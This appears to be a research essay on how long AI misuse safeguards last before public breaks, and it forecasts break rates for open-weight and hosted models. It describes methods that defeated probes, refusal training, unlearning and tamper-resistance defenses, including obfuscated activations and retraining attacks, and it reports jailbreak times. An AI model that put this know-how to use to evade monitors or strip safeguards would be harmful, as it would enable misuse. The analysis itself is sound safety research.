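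The same work found that multiple-choice tests can mislead anyone counting breaks. Rerouting garbles long answers but may leave a one-letter answer intact, so a circuit breaker can look broken on such a test when the model still can't write a usable paragraph.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training adapts the adversarial training used for image classifiers, but it attacks a language model's internal activity instead of its input. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) divides the model into two parts. The first, f, turns a prompt x into internal activity, and the second, g, turns that activity into an answer. Both depend on the weights θ. The training looks for weights that minimise the sum, over all the prompts, of

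L(g_θ(f_θ(x) + δ), y),

where y is the harmless answer the model should give, L measures how far the model is from giving it, and δ is a limited change to the internal activity. The computer chooses δ to push the model towards a specific harmful answer, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives y despite the push. It also trains on ordinary text to preserve the model's other abilities.

Many different prompts may cause similar internal activity, so training against changes to that activity could protect against attacks nobody has written yet. Unlike a circuit breaker, this method teaches the model to give a definite answer.

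The defense appeared in July 2024, and the human testers defeated it the next month. Their successful attacks took 17.3 minutes on average, the longest for any of the four defenses in the study. On each of the three open-source defenses, including this one, people succeeded at least 19 percentage points more often than six automated attacks combined. The result counts as a substantial reduction in robustness. Because the study has no undefended model for comparison, it doesn't show that the training was useless.

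### Probes that watch the model

A probe leaves the model alone and reads its activity. In its simplest form it calculates

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of numbers from one or more layers, w is a list of learned weights, one for each number, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. If p is too high, the system stops the answer or passes it to a more careful check.

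In the June 2024 tests, probes did nearly as well as circuit breakers, but Zou and colleagues noted that the attackers hadn't known about the probes. Six months later, *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) showed that attackers could get harmful behavior past several types of monitor, including probes, by keeping the model's internal activity inconspicuous. Such disguised activity was common, so a defender can't expect to block it all by learning from a few examples.

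Companies have adopted probes anyway, mainly because they add almost no computation. A probe reads activity that the model has already calculated. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token for one mid-sized model. Running even a small separate model as a monitor would take about 8 billion.

Anthropic's system uses a probe to screen every conversation for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate model. In a month's trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries. Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one attack that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight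 target questions, but none that worked on all eight.

This is one of the few safeguards with a survival time measured in hours of attack. One serious vulnerability in 1,736 hours implies a half-life of about 1,200 hours if the rate of discovery is constant. Because there was only one event, the 95 per cent range for the half-life runs from roughly 200 hours to more than 40,000. The new system may not be much stronger than Anthropic's earlier one, which had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts on the new system would produce one or none about 12 per cent of the time.

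Paid contests can also miss attacks that specialists find. Contestants found no attack that worked on every question against an intermediate version of the system, but experts outside the contest later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Google DeepMind's results are less encouraging about determined attackers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that look for requests for help with hacking, a hard subject because security staff ask for much the same things. The probe they selected for further tests wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding requests. The share of attacks it missed depended heavily on how they arrived:

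| Kind of attack | Missed by the probe |
|---|---|
| Short, direct requests | 8.6% |
| Requests buried in very long prompts | 3.0% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | 26.3% |
| Requests that another AI model had disguised | 42.5% |

The improvement on long prompts was large, since a simple averaging probe missed 99 per cent of those attacks. Passing the uncertain 8 per cent of cases to a full language model also gave fewer errors than either method alone. But Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google has still deployed probes in Gemini, which makes sense if most misuse comes from people who don't adapt their prompts to evade them.

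OpenAI uses similar classifiers on its own research systems to catch misbehavior by the model rather than by a customer. According to SecurityWeek, the monitoring that the company described in August 2026 inspects a model's activity at every token it produces and escalates anything unusual.

Someone who downloads a model can leave out these probes, however well they work on a company's servers, just as they can leave out the screening and monitoring that Z.ai added to GLM-5.3. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training change the model's weights, so they are the only safeguards here that a developer can ship with the model.

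Outsiders have tested these safeguards unevenly. The re-evaluations of circuit breakers all used text, so they provide little evidence about the versions for pictures and AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI tested various versions of Anthropic's system, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report a separate result from these testers for the final version. The figures for Gemini's probes come from Google DeepMind's own tests, so a survival table should count those probes as censored at release.

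## Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Circuit breakers are stored in a model's weights, but their designers didn't build them to survive further training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) took a model with circuit breakers and retrained it on harmful material. Jailbreaks then succeeded 84.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 per cent for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

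The more ambitious goal of tamper resistance is a model that stays safe, or becomes useless, when someone trains it on harmful material. The model must also be worth publishing because, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, a developer could otherwise get perfect tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with random noise.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, set out four conditions for a successful defense. It should greatly increase the training an attacker needs, leave the model's ordinary abilities intact, work against harmful material that the designers didn't use, and still let other people train the model for harmless purposes. The last condition is hard to meet because teaching a model to summarise medical records and teaching it to help with a weapon are the same operation on different text. A defense that made all training fail would remove one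 of the main reasons for publishing weights.

### Two strategies and four templates

In their May 2026 survey, Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen such defenses, twelve of them published since 2025, into two strategies. Twelve use anchoring, which is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. The other three use self-destruction, which lets the model learn that behavior but is meant to make its general ability collapse in the process.

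The survey also finds that the fifteen defenses add only four kinds of objective, or loss templates, to ordinary safety training.

| What the added training does | Examples | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model safe under small changes to its weights or internal activity | Vaccine, VAA | A small region around the released weights |
| Removes useful structure from the model's internal activity on harmful text | Representation noising | The internal activity as it was at release |
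| Simulates an attack and penalises a bad result | TAR, Booster, CTRAP | The model during attacks like the simulated one |
| Links learning harmful behavior to losing general ability | SEAM, SDD | The model for as long as the link holds |

Simulating an attack is the most flexible of these, because it can serve either strategy. The computer looks for weights θ that minimise

L_align(θ) + λR(θ′).

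L_align is low if the released model is safe and useful. θ′ is the weights after a simulated attack, R is a penalty for results the defender doesn't want, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. R is high if the attacked model has become harmful, in the case of anchoring, or is still useful, in the case of self-destruction.

Suppose one version of a model has an L_align of 1.0, but the simulated attack quickly breaks its safeguards, so R is 3.0. A second version is somewhat worse as released, with an L_align of 1.4, but it resists the attack, and its R is 0.5. If λ is 0.5, the totals are 2.5 and 1.65, and training favours the second version. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.3 and 1.45, and training favours the first. Resistance therefore tends to reduce ordinary ability, and the defender chooses how much to give up by setting λ.

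The formula includes R only at θ′, the end of a simulated attack that has to be short because the computer repeats it throughout training. A model could score well at θ′ and still fail if a real attacker trained it ten times longer. Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four templates have a similar limit, since each relies on narrow assumptions about the attacker and nothing enforces the protection after release.

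### Representation noising and TAR

Representation noising (RepNoise), published in May 2024, trains a model so that harmful text produces internal activity resembling random noise. This should leave little usable information for an attacker who retrains the model. Rosati and colleagues tested it on a small Llama 2 chat model, using a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. Their heaviest attacks raised the ordinary model's score from 0.05 to more than 0.7, while the protected model never scored above 0.13.

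TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, followed in August 2024. Tamirisa and colleagues first suppressed a Llama 3 model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, then trained the model to resist simulated attempts to restore that knowledge. They tested it on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent. In biology, the ordinary model scored 70.5 per cent and the protected one 28.1. After a range of retraining attacks, the protected model averaged 35.2 per cent, compared with 64.9 for an earlier method. TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by 10.6 points on average.

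Tamirisa and colleagues originally claimed that TAR could withstand up to 5,000 training steps, each a single adjustment of the weights, and reported testing it against 28 attacks. In a revised version of the paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps and report 26 attacks.

On 10 December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which tested two defenses, RepNoise and TAR. They chose these two because each had been published with a clear definition of the attacker and of what would count as failure, and they mostly used attacks that the defenses were claimed to resist. Both defenses failed. The original tests had missed attacks that succeed only some of the time because they included too little of the ordinary variation between training runs.

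For RepNoise, the most harmful of five repeated runs produced a model almost as harmful as the unprotected one at two of the three attack strengths. For TAR, Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks, and the attacker's best run in each case brought the biology score back above 60 per cent. The original figures were within the range they found, so the designers had reported real results that happened to be favourable. The TAR paper also reported an attack that largely broke the safeguard, but did not emphasise it in its security claims.

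TAR's side effects were worse than the original tests had suggested. The protected model often produced nonsense, which cut its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 74.4 per cent to 4.8. It also produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". In one test set of harmful requests outside biology, it complied with 32 per cent, up from 22.

Qi and colleagues accept that both methods may still make attacks harder in some cases, and that later versions could be stronger. They recommend narrower claims, like the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, so a burglar who gets in after an hour has not shown that the rating was wrong.

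### Unlearning

Some researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models so that users can't extract it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, March 2024) introduced a method for doing this and a way to test it. The test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking that are close to dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. The method, first called CUT and later RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous subjects and is meant to preserve it on everything else.

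They proposed unlearning mainly for hosted models, so that a customer who got past the refusals would find the knowledge gone. They reported that adversarial attacks could not recover the knowledge, but they did not claim that the unlearning would survive retraining. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024), the original work had found that further training easily undid the protection.

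The narrower claim failed within months. The human testers who defeated Cygnet in August 2024 also extracted hazardous knowledge from a model treated with RMU. In September Łucki and colleagues recovered essentially all of it. Unlearning had lowered their model's score on the biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent, and their most successful attack raised it to 64.7, with hardly any loss of general ability.

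These results suggest that the knowledge was never removed from the weights. Deeb and Roger tested this directly in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (October 2024). They illustrate the difference between hiding and removing knowledge with the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If a model had lost that fact, its weights would not indicate whether the year was 1948 or 1949.

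Deeb and Roger retaught a model some of the facts it had supposedly unlearned, such as the dates of historical events. Its accuracy also recovered on the other unlearned facts, which nobody could work out from the retaught ones. For every unlearning method they tested, accuracy on these other facts returned to at least 88 per cent of its level before unlearning. This slightly overstates the recovery, because a model with no knowledge would still get some answers right by guessing. If the original score was 65 per cent and guessing gives 25 per cent, a return to 57 per cent means that about four fifths of the knowledge came back.

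### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues took six defenses from their survey and tested them on four small open-weight models. They attacked each combination at three strengths, for 72 runs in total, and measured the models' harmfulness and general ability throughout training.

In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1, under the strongest attack, all six protected models finished within 0.013 of the unprotected one, so the defenses made practically no difference.

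The count of 72 out of 72 is less decisive than it sounds, because any increase counted and the smallest was 0.022. The defense VAA kept one model, Zephyr, at or below 0.069 throughout, but Zephyr with VAA was also a much weaker model. Before any attack, it answered 42.5 per cent of general questions correctly, compared with 66.4 per cent for the ordinary version. After the strongest attack, it answered 37.8 per cent correctly.

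Some attackers would also have ended up with a damaged model. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked Qwen3 with VAA at full strength, its harmfulness rose to 0.241, but its general score fell from 45.5 to 25.5 per cent, roughly what guessing would give, which left the model of little use to an attacker. CTRAP, which is supposed to make an attacked model collapse, did much less damage to Zephyr. Harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while the general score fell only from 57.4 to 50.1 per cent.

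The tests covered each combination only once at each strength, and none of the six defenses removes harmful information like RepNoise does. VAA might also have failed on Zephyr if the longest attack had continued. The results do not necessarily contradict the claims made for the six defenses, because their designers tested them against attacks of a fixed length. Some of the fifteen defenses in the survey were also meant for companies that retrain models on a customer's behalf and can intervene during the training.

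### TamperBench

Papers on tamper resistance are hard to compare because they have used such different attacks and measures. In *TamperBench* (February 2026), Hossain, Tseng and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, they searched for the version of the attack that made the model most harmful without reducing its general ability by more than a tenth.

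At least one kind of tampering worked well on each of the 21 models, with worst-case harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models below are ordered from most to least harmful after tampering.

| Model | Worst-case harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 4B, before safety and chat training | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with CRL, an extension of circuit breakers | 0.87 |
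| Qwen3 4B | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with TAR | 0.76 |

TAR gave the most protection of the five ready-made defended models, which also included one with circuit breakers and one with latent adversarial training. TAR did considerably better under a second scoring program, with an average harmfulness of 0.41 after malicious tampering, against 0.76 for the unprotected model. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18 per cent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 45 per cent for the ordinary version. Part of the gap came from answers that were not in the requested format, and a more lenient grader that allowed for this raised the score to 24 per cent.

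Hossain and colleagues also built seven defenses and applied them to three models. Four of the defenses left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the unprotected level on two of the models. Another two lowered the Llama models' scores on the knowledge test to between 7 and 9 per cent, slightly below the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten options per question.

Small models sometimes looked more resistant than large ones, mainly because their harmful answers were poor. In a preliminary test of larger models, one kind of retraining brought Llama 3 70B to a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. The defenses have mostly been developed on small models, so this is discouraging for anyone hoping to use them on the larger models that matter most.

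The results were better against a deliberately weakened attack. Hossain and colleagues adjusted Booster's settings for this test, and Booster cut Qwen3 8B's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defense could help a firm that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while adapting it to the firm's own documents, but it would not stop someone who set out to remove the refusals.

### Attacks that need no retraining

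Most of these defenses are designed to stop an attacker who retrains the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (May 2026) showed in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that retraining may be unnecessary. They protected models with TAR and with SEAM, a 2025 defense that makes the weight changes that teach harmful behavior oppose those that support general ability. The harmful knowledge was still in the weights, and they reached it without any further training. Attack success against an 8-billion-weight Llama model with SEAM rose from 2 per cent or less to between 73 and 96 per cent on three sets of harmful requests.

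This overstates what a single attempt would achieve, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 variants and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. They did almost as well against SEAM with ten variants chosen in advance. TAR held up better, with 26 per cent of one set of requests answered, but the paper gives both 33 and 77 per cent for what appears to be the same test of TAR on another set. Kuo and colleagues also propose an addition to such defenses that lowers the success of these attacks by 10 to 20 per cent.

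### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the data before training, so that the model never learns it. Unlike every safeguard discussed so far, this leaves no hidden knowledge for an attacker to uncover. Deeb and Roger dismissed the idea as impractical in 2024 because training datasets are so large.

Less than a year later, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) showed that a safeguard could survive extensive retraining, at least in small models. The study trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after automatically filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted retraining on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, about two thousand books' worth. This was more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood, and there was no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

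*Deep Ignorance* also reports that a filtered model can still use dangerous information when someone puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't already have the material and can't easily find it.

The resistance figures also come from the people who built the models. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Stephen Casper and others, which found that designers of tamper-resistant safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred. TamperBench deals with refusals and did not test filtered models. The claim is more believable for filtered models than it was for TAR, because retraining has to supply knowledge the model lacks instead of uncovering knowledge it already has, but it needs the same outside testing.

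Moonshot has since tried filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a different subject, hacking. Leaving out hacking-related data cut the model's hacking score from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent, which doubled the share of tasks it failed. The previous model had scored only 33 per cent, according to Constantin's report on the release, so filtering cancelled about a sixth of the improvement from one model to the next.

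Hacking is probably harder to filter than biology. Much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming, and few people would want a model that lacked it. Knowledge of dangerous viruses is more specialised, so most users wouldn't miss it. Li, Pan and colleagues made a similar point about unlearning in 2024, warning that removing knowledge of hacking could harm defenders as much as attackers.

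### What counts as a break

Anyone with enough data and computing power can teach a model something it doesn't know, so that alone can't count as breaking a safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who spend a large fraction of what it cost to train the model, because they could train an unprotected one instead. Any claim of tamper resistance therefore needs to specify the attacker's budget, like the 15 minutes in the safe's rating.

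The *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would count as broken if someone showed publicly that a filtered model can learn the missing biology with clearly less training than its designers said it could withstand. If designers don't say how much training a safeguard should withstand, a tester could compare the protected model with a similar one that never had the knowledge. If the protected model learns it much faster, the knowledge was probably still there. Łucki and colleagues used this reasoning when they found that models trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge recovered it disproportionately fast.

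To disprove Moonshot's more modest claim, that it was not advancing the frontier of open-weight hacking, someone would have to cheaply retrain Kimi K3.1 Pro to hack better than the best open-weight alternative. The "unrestricted" copy that appeared within a week of release doesn't disprove the claim, because removing refusals makes a model more willing to help but doesn't supply the missing training data.

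| Safeguard | Released | First public break | Survival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (CUT, later RMU) | March 2024 | August 2024 | 5 months |
| RepNoise | May 2024 | December 2024 | 7 months |
| TAR | August 2024 | December 2024 | 4 months |
| SEAM | 2025 | May 2026, without retraining | 5 to 17 months |
| Filtering in *Deep Ignorance* | August 2025 | None established | Censored at 16 months |
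| Filtering in Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | None established | Censored at 1 month |

Counting SEAM as a survivor would be misleading, because a developer who had relied on it to prevent misuse would have seen it fail. The case is borderline, though. SEAM's designers claimed resistance to retraining, and the attack involved none, so under a strict reading it could be called unbroken.

The median of the three exact intervals is 5 months, but the intervals aren't independent. TAR begins with a step much like RMU and RepNoise, pushing the model's activity on harmful text towards randomness. Boyi Wei, Yangsibo Huang and Peter Henderson also worked on both the September re-evaluation of unlearning and the December re-evaluation of RepNoise and TAR.

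The two censored times measure only calendar time. If they ran only to the last serious outside attempt to retrain each model, both filtered releases would be censored at or near zero, because the evidence for their strength comes from the developers' own tests.

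## What the base rates predict for open-weight safeguards

Attackers broke most copy protection and most of the tested adversarial-example defenses within a year of release. New ciphers lasted much longer. A dash in the table means that the records don't support giving a figure.

| Group | Cases | Broken within a month | Within a year | Within five years | Does the hazard fall with age? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
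| Film and cable encryption | 4 | 0% | 50% | 100% | – |
| Consoles and other locked devices | 12 | 33% | 92% | 100% | – |
| AES candidates, 1998 | 15 | – | 33% | – | – |
| Post-quantum submissions, 2017 | 69 | 12% | 30% | 48% | Yes |
| Adversarial-example papers, 2016 to 2018 | 16 | – | 88% | – | – |
| Adversarial-example defenses re-examined in 2020 | 13 | 0% | – | 100% | – |

The one-month figure for devices could be slightly higher, because the hackers' table lists the iPod only as broken within its first year. For the post-quantum submissions, the one-month figure uses a looser definition of a break than the other two, and the one-year figure covers about 13 months. The table here omits the Xbox One, which drew attention because it had lasted so long, and Denuvo, which has had too few versions for a meaningful percentage.

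Only the post-quantum group is large enough to show how the hazard changes with age, and its hazard fell by about four fifths after the first round. Copy protection may not follow the same pattern, because older games protected by Denuvo looked safe until the 2026 bypass defeated the protection on old and new games alike.

### Which field is closest?

| | Copy protection | Ciphers | Adversarial-example defenses | Open-weight safeguards |
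|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the attacker hold the whole object? | Yes | All but the key | Usually, in tests | Yes |
| Is there a secret key? | Yes, hidden in the product | Yes, out of the attacker's reach | No | No |
| Can the defender repair it after release? | Sometimes | For future messages | If hosted | No |
| Is the security claim precise? | Rarely | Yes | Usually | Mostly in research papers |
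| How strong is the motive? | Strong for popular products | Strong, but few people have the skill | Mostly academic | Strong |
| Can one break serve everyone? | Yes | Often | Often | Yes |

Copy protection is the closest match for a model that has only refusal training, because the attacker holds the whole product and one unlocked copy can serve everybody. Both remaining differences favor the attacker of an AI model. A cracker has to find a hidden key or untangle deliberately confusing code, whereas someone removing refusals uses the same training methods that firms use to adapt models to their own documents. Console makers can also send repairs over the network, as Microsoft did for years with the Xbox One, but a model's developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

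The number of attackers differs too. At times only a handful of people could crack Denuvo, so a single lawsuit could slow them down. At least 1,055 producers have published models with refusals removed.

Adversarial-example defenses are a better match for circuit breakers and for defenses against retraining. Both kinds of defense come from research papers that state what the defense should withstand, and other researchers then try to prove the paper wrong. They are often the same researchers. Carlini, for example, helped break both the image defenses and circuit breakers. Designers in both fields have also made the mistake of testing a defense thoroughly against attacks that nobody had adapted to it. But the attacker of an image classifier has to keep each change too small to notice, while the owner of a model file can alter it without limit, so the record of image defenses should somewhat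 overestimate how long these safeguards will last.

The case for comparing safeguards to ciphers is strongest for models whose developers filtered dangerous material out of the training data. A cipher is secure because the attacker lacks the key, and a filtered model is safer because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. But each bit added to a key doubles the work of guessing it, so a cipher's designer can put the attack out of reach of ordinary computers. Model developers have no similar way to double the work of teaching a model biology, and training gets cheaper every year.

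Ciphers also have the best data, because NIST's lists of candidates are complete. This is a reason to trust the 30 per cent figure for new ciphers, but it doesn't make ciphers more similar to refusal training.

### Forecasts for the first year

Laplace's rule gives the chance that attackers will break the next case within a year:

- locked devices: (11 + 1)/(12 + 2) = 86 per cent
- adversarial-example defenses: (14 + 1)/(16 + 2) = 83 per cent
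- ciphers, with both groups combined: (26 + 1)/(84 + 2) = 31 per cent

Choosing between copy protection and adversarial examples as the base rate changes the forecast by only three percentage points, while choosing ciphers changes it by more than fifty. If ciphers get a weight of w and the other two fields share the rest, the forecast is about 0.85(1 − w) + 0.31w. Each tenth of the weight moved to ciphers lowers it by about five points.

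The result is less sensitive to double counting. If the twelve devices provide only as much evidence as six independent ones, with the same share broken, the estimate for devices drops from 86 to 81 per cent. Adding the four film and cable schemes to the twelve devices lowers it to 14/18, or 78 per cent.

For a new model with refusal training only, the event to forecast is the appearance of an altered version that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability, even if the developer never claimed to prevent this. The copy-protection record suggests an 86 per cent chance of this within a year, but the AI record suggests that is too low. All five models with dated evidence lost their refusals within seven months, and adding them to the devices gives (16 + 1)/(17 + 2), or 89 per cent. This figure still doesn't reflect how quickly those models were broken, because the calculation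 treats a break after one week the same as one after eleven months.

Assuming a constant hazard lets the estimate account for how quickly the safeguards were broken. The five intervals add up to at most 55 weeks, so the hazard was at least 5/55, or 0.09 per week. At that rate, fewer than 1 per cent of models would keep their refusals for a year. The five cases are a biased sample because a model enters the list only once somebody reports an altered version. But the two models without dates have almost certainly lost their refusals too, so the bias is probably small. For any model that many people want to use, a reasonable estimate is a 95 to 99 per cent chance of losing its refusals within a year.

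The one-month forecast is less certain. The same hazard gives 32 per cent, close to the 36 per cent that Laplace's rule gives for locked devices. The safeguards on the three most recent models with dates, gpt-oss, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, lasted at most 10 weeks in total, which raises the one-month figure to 72 per cent. Laplace's rule gives 71 per cent for the five devices released from 2006 onwards, of which hackers broke four within about a month. This agreement is weak evidence, because the starting year could have been chosen to produce a match. The AI intervals are also maximums, so the true chance is probably higher. For a prominent release, a 70 to 95 per cent chance of a break within a month seems right.

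A new circuit-level safeguard has a better chance of lasting. The record of adversarial-example defenses suggests an 83 per cent chance that it will be broken within a year. Testers weakened both circuit breakers and latent adversarial training within about six weeks, and adding these two cases raises the estimate to 17/20, or 85 per cent. Using only the two AI cases gives 3/4. The estimated chance of a break within a year is therefore 75 to 85 per cent, if someone capable makes a serious attempt.

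The chance of a public break depends heavily on whether anyone seriously tests the safeguard. When Carlini and colleagues found 211 adversarial-example defenses with code, researchers had published breaks of just over thirty, or about one in seven. An obscure safeguard with a one-in-seven chance of a serious test has about a 12 per cent chance of a public break in its first year. An equally weak safeguard in a widely used model, with a 90 per cent chance of a serious test, has about a 75 per cent chance.

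Three AI defenses against retraining (unlearning, RepNoise and TAR) were broken within a year, and a fourth, SEAM, lasted between 5 and 17 months. These cases alone give a new defense a 67 or 83 per cent chance of being broken within a year, depending on whether SEAM was. Adding the adversarial-example papers gives 82 or 86 per cent. The forecast is therefore 67 to 86 per cent, again if somebody tests the defense seriously. Zloczower and colleagues' 72 runs support the upper half of that range, although they didn't necessarily contradict the designers' claims.

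Filtered training data needs a separate forecast. The cipher rate is 31 per cent. *Deep Ignorance* has been public for more than a year with no established break, and Laplace's rule gives a similar figure of 1/3 for that single case, though on almost no evidence. OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, which has been public for about as long. If that filtering counts as a second unbroken case, the figure falls to 1/4. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that filtering in open-weight protein models was effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training). These are specialised models rather than chatbots, and teaching a model something it lacks doesn't always count as a break. The result is still a reason to go above the cipher rate, to perhaps 30 to 60 per cent if the filtering is tested.

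| New release | Closest older field | Its one-year rate | Forecast after the AI record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | Copy protection | 86% | 95–99% |
| Circuit-level safeguard | Adversarial examples | 83% | 75–85%, if seriously tested |
| Defense against retraining | Adversarial examples | 83% | 67–86%, if seriously tested |
| Filtered training data | Ciphers | 31% | 30–60%, if seriously tested |

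The base rates from the older fields thus overestimated how long refusal training would last and were about right for the research defenses. If *Deep Ignorance* survives outside testing, the rates from copy protection and adversarial examples will both have underestimated how long filtering lasts.

### Attack times on hosted models

Defenders who keep the weights, as they do with hosted models, can make safeguards harder to break. In December 2025 AISI compared the safeguards of two leading hosted models released six months apart. Its testers looked for a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's. One expert took about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier model, while breaking the later one took over 7 hours and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one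 of the most heavily defended subjects.

This is about a fortyfold increase in half a year, but AISI had still broken every system it had tested. The increase was also far from general. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

| Target | Time an expert needed |
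|---|---|
| Earlier hosted model, biological misuse | about 10 minutes |
| Later hosted model, biological misuse | over 7 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, hacking, June 2026 | hours for a single exchange, days for longer tasks |
| GPT-5.6, hacking, July 2026 | often hours |
| Open-weight releases tested by FAR.AI | never more than a few hours |

The Claude figures come from CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which cites Anthropic's account of AISI's work. They seem to conflict with Anthropic's statement that thousands of hours of testing, some of it by AISI, had found no universal jailbreak. Both can be true if the attack that AISI extended over several days covered too narrow a range of requests to meet Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak.

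OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing. Its testers could see the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policies, so an ordinary attacker would probably have needed longer. OpenAI worked to block each attack before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

The newest results are better for defenders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found more jailbreaks, which it then addressed. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. Neither set of results includes an attack time from AISI, so they can't extend the series that began with 10 minutes and 7 hours.

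FAR.AI tested about 1,500 combinations of mostly public jailbreaks against four hosted models. None worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while hundreds worked on each of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave. The test left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, so passing it is a minimum standard. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break the best hosted models.

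A company that hosts its model can protect it, but doesn't always do so. AISI found that the safeguards on open-weight models broke much faster than those on well-defended hosted models, but about as fast as those on poorly defended ones. A published summary of Davies's talk puts the difference between open-weight and closed systems at a factor of fifteen. More capable models weren't reliably safer. In a public contest, a model's score on a hard science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack. AISI attributes most of the improvement to the money and effort companies put into defense.

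Much of that effort went into separate monitors and quickly fixing reported jailbreaks, neither of which protects a downloaded copy. A hosting company can also withdraw the model. Within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken it. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic shut off all public access, as CNAS recounts. The severity of the jailbreak remained in dispute.

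### Is delay worth having?

A safeguard that is certain to fail can still be useful if other people prepare in the meantime. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable hosted models create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but most attackers can't yet use it. During that time, software makers can repair flaws and governments can write rules.

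The buffer ends when an open-weight model with the same ability loses its refusals. If open models lag by L weeks and their refusals last s weeks, the buffer is L + s. AISI currently estimates the lag for hacking at four to seven months, or 17 to 30 weeks. The refusals of the two most recent models with known dates lasted at most one week and five weeks. At those upper limits, refusals made up between 3 per cent (1 of 31 weeks) and 23 per cent (5 of 22 weeks) of the buffer, and the lag made up the rest.

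That lag is getting shorter. Open models were 6 to 10 months behind on hacking in AISI's 2025 tests. Some defenders need much longer than either figure, such as the hospitals Gleave cites that take over a year to install software patches. A safeguard that survived retraining for a year would help them more than anything else discussed here, because it would at least double the time they have.

Delaying the misuse of an AI model is useful only if someone uses the time to prepare, whereas the twelve weeks that Denuvo gave a new game were useful in themselves. Delay helps more against hacking than against biological weapons because a repaired software flaw stays repaired.

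Another argument for imperfect safeguards is that they deter some people by making attacks more expensive. This is plausible for hosted models, where each attacker has to find a jailbreak or obtain one that still works. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports attack costs ranging from $58 for the weakest model FAR.AI tested to more than $14,000 for the strongest. The higher price would deter many petty criminals who would pay $58.

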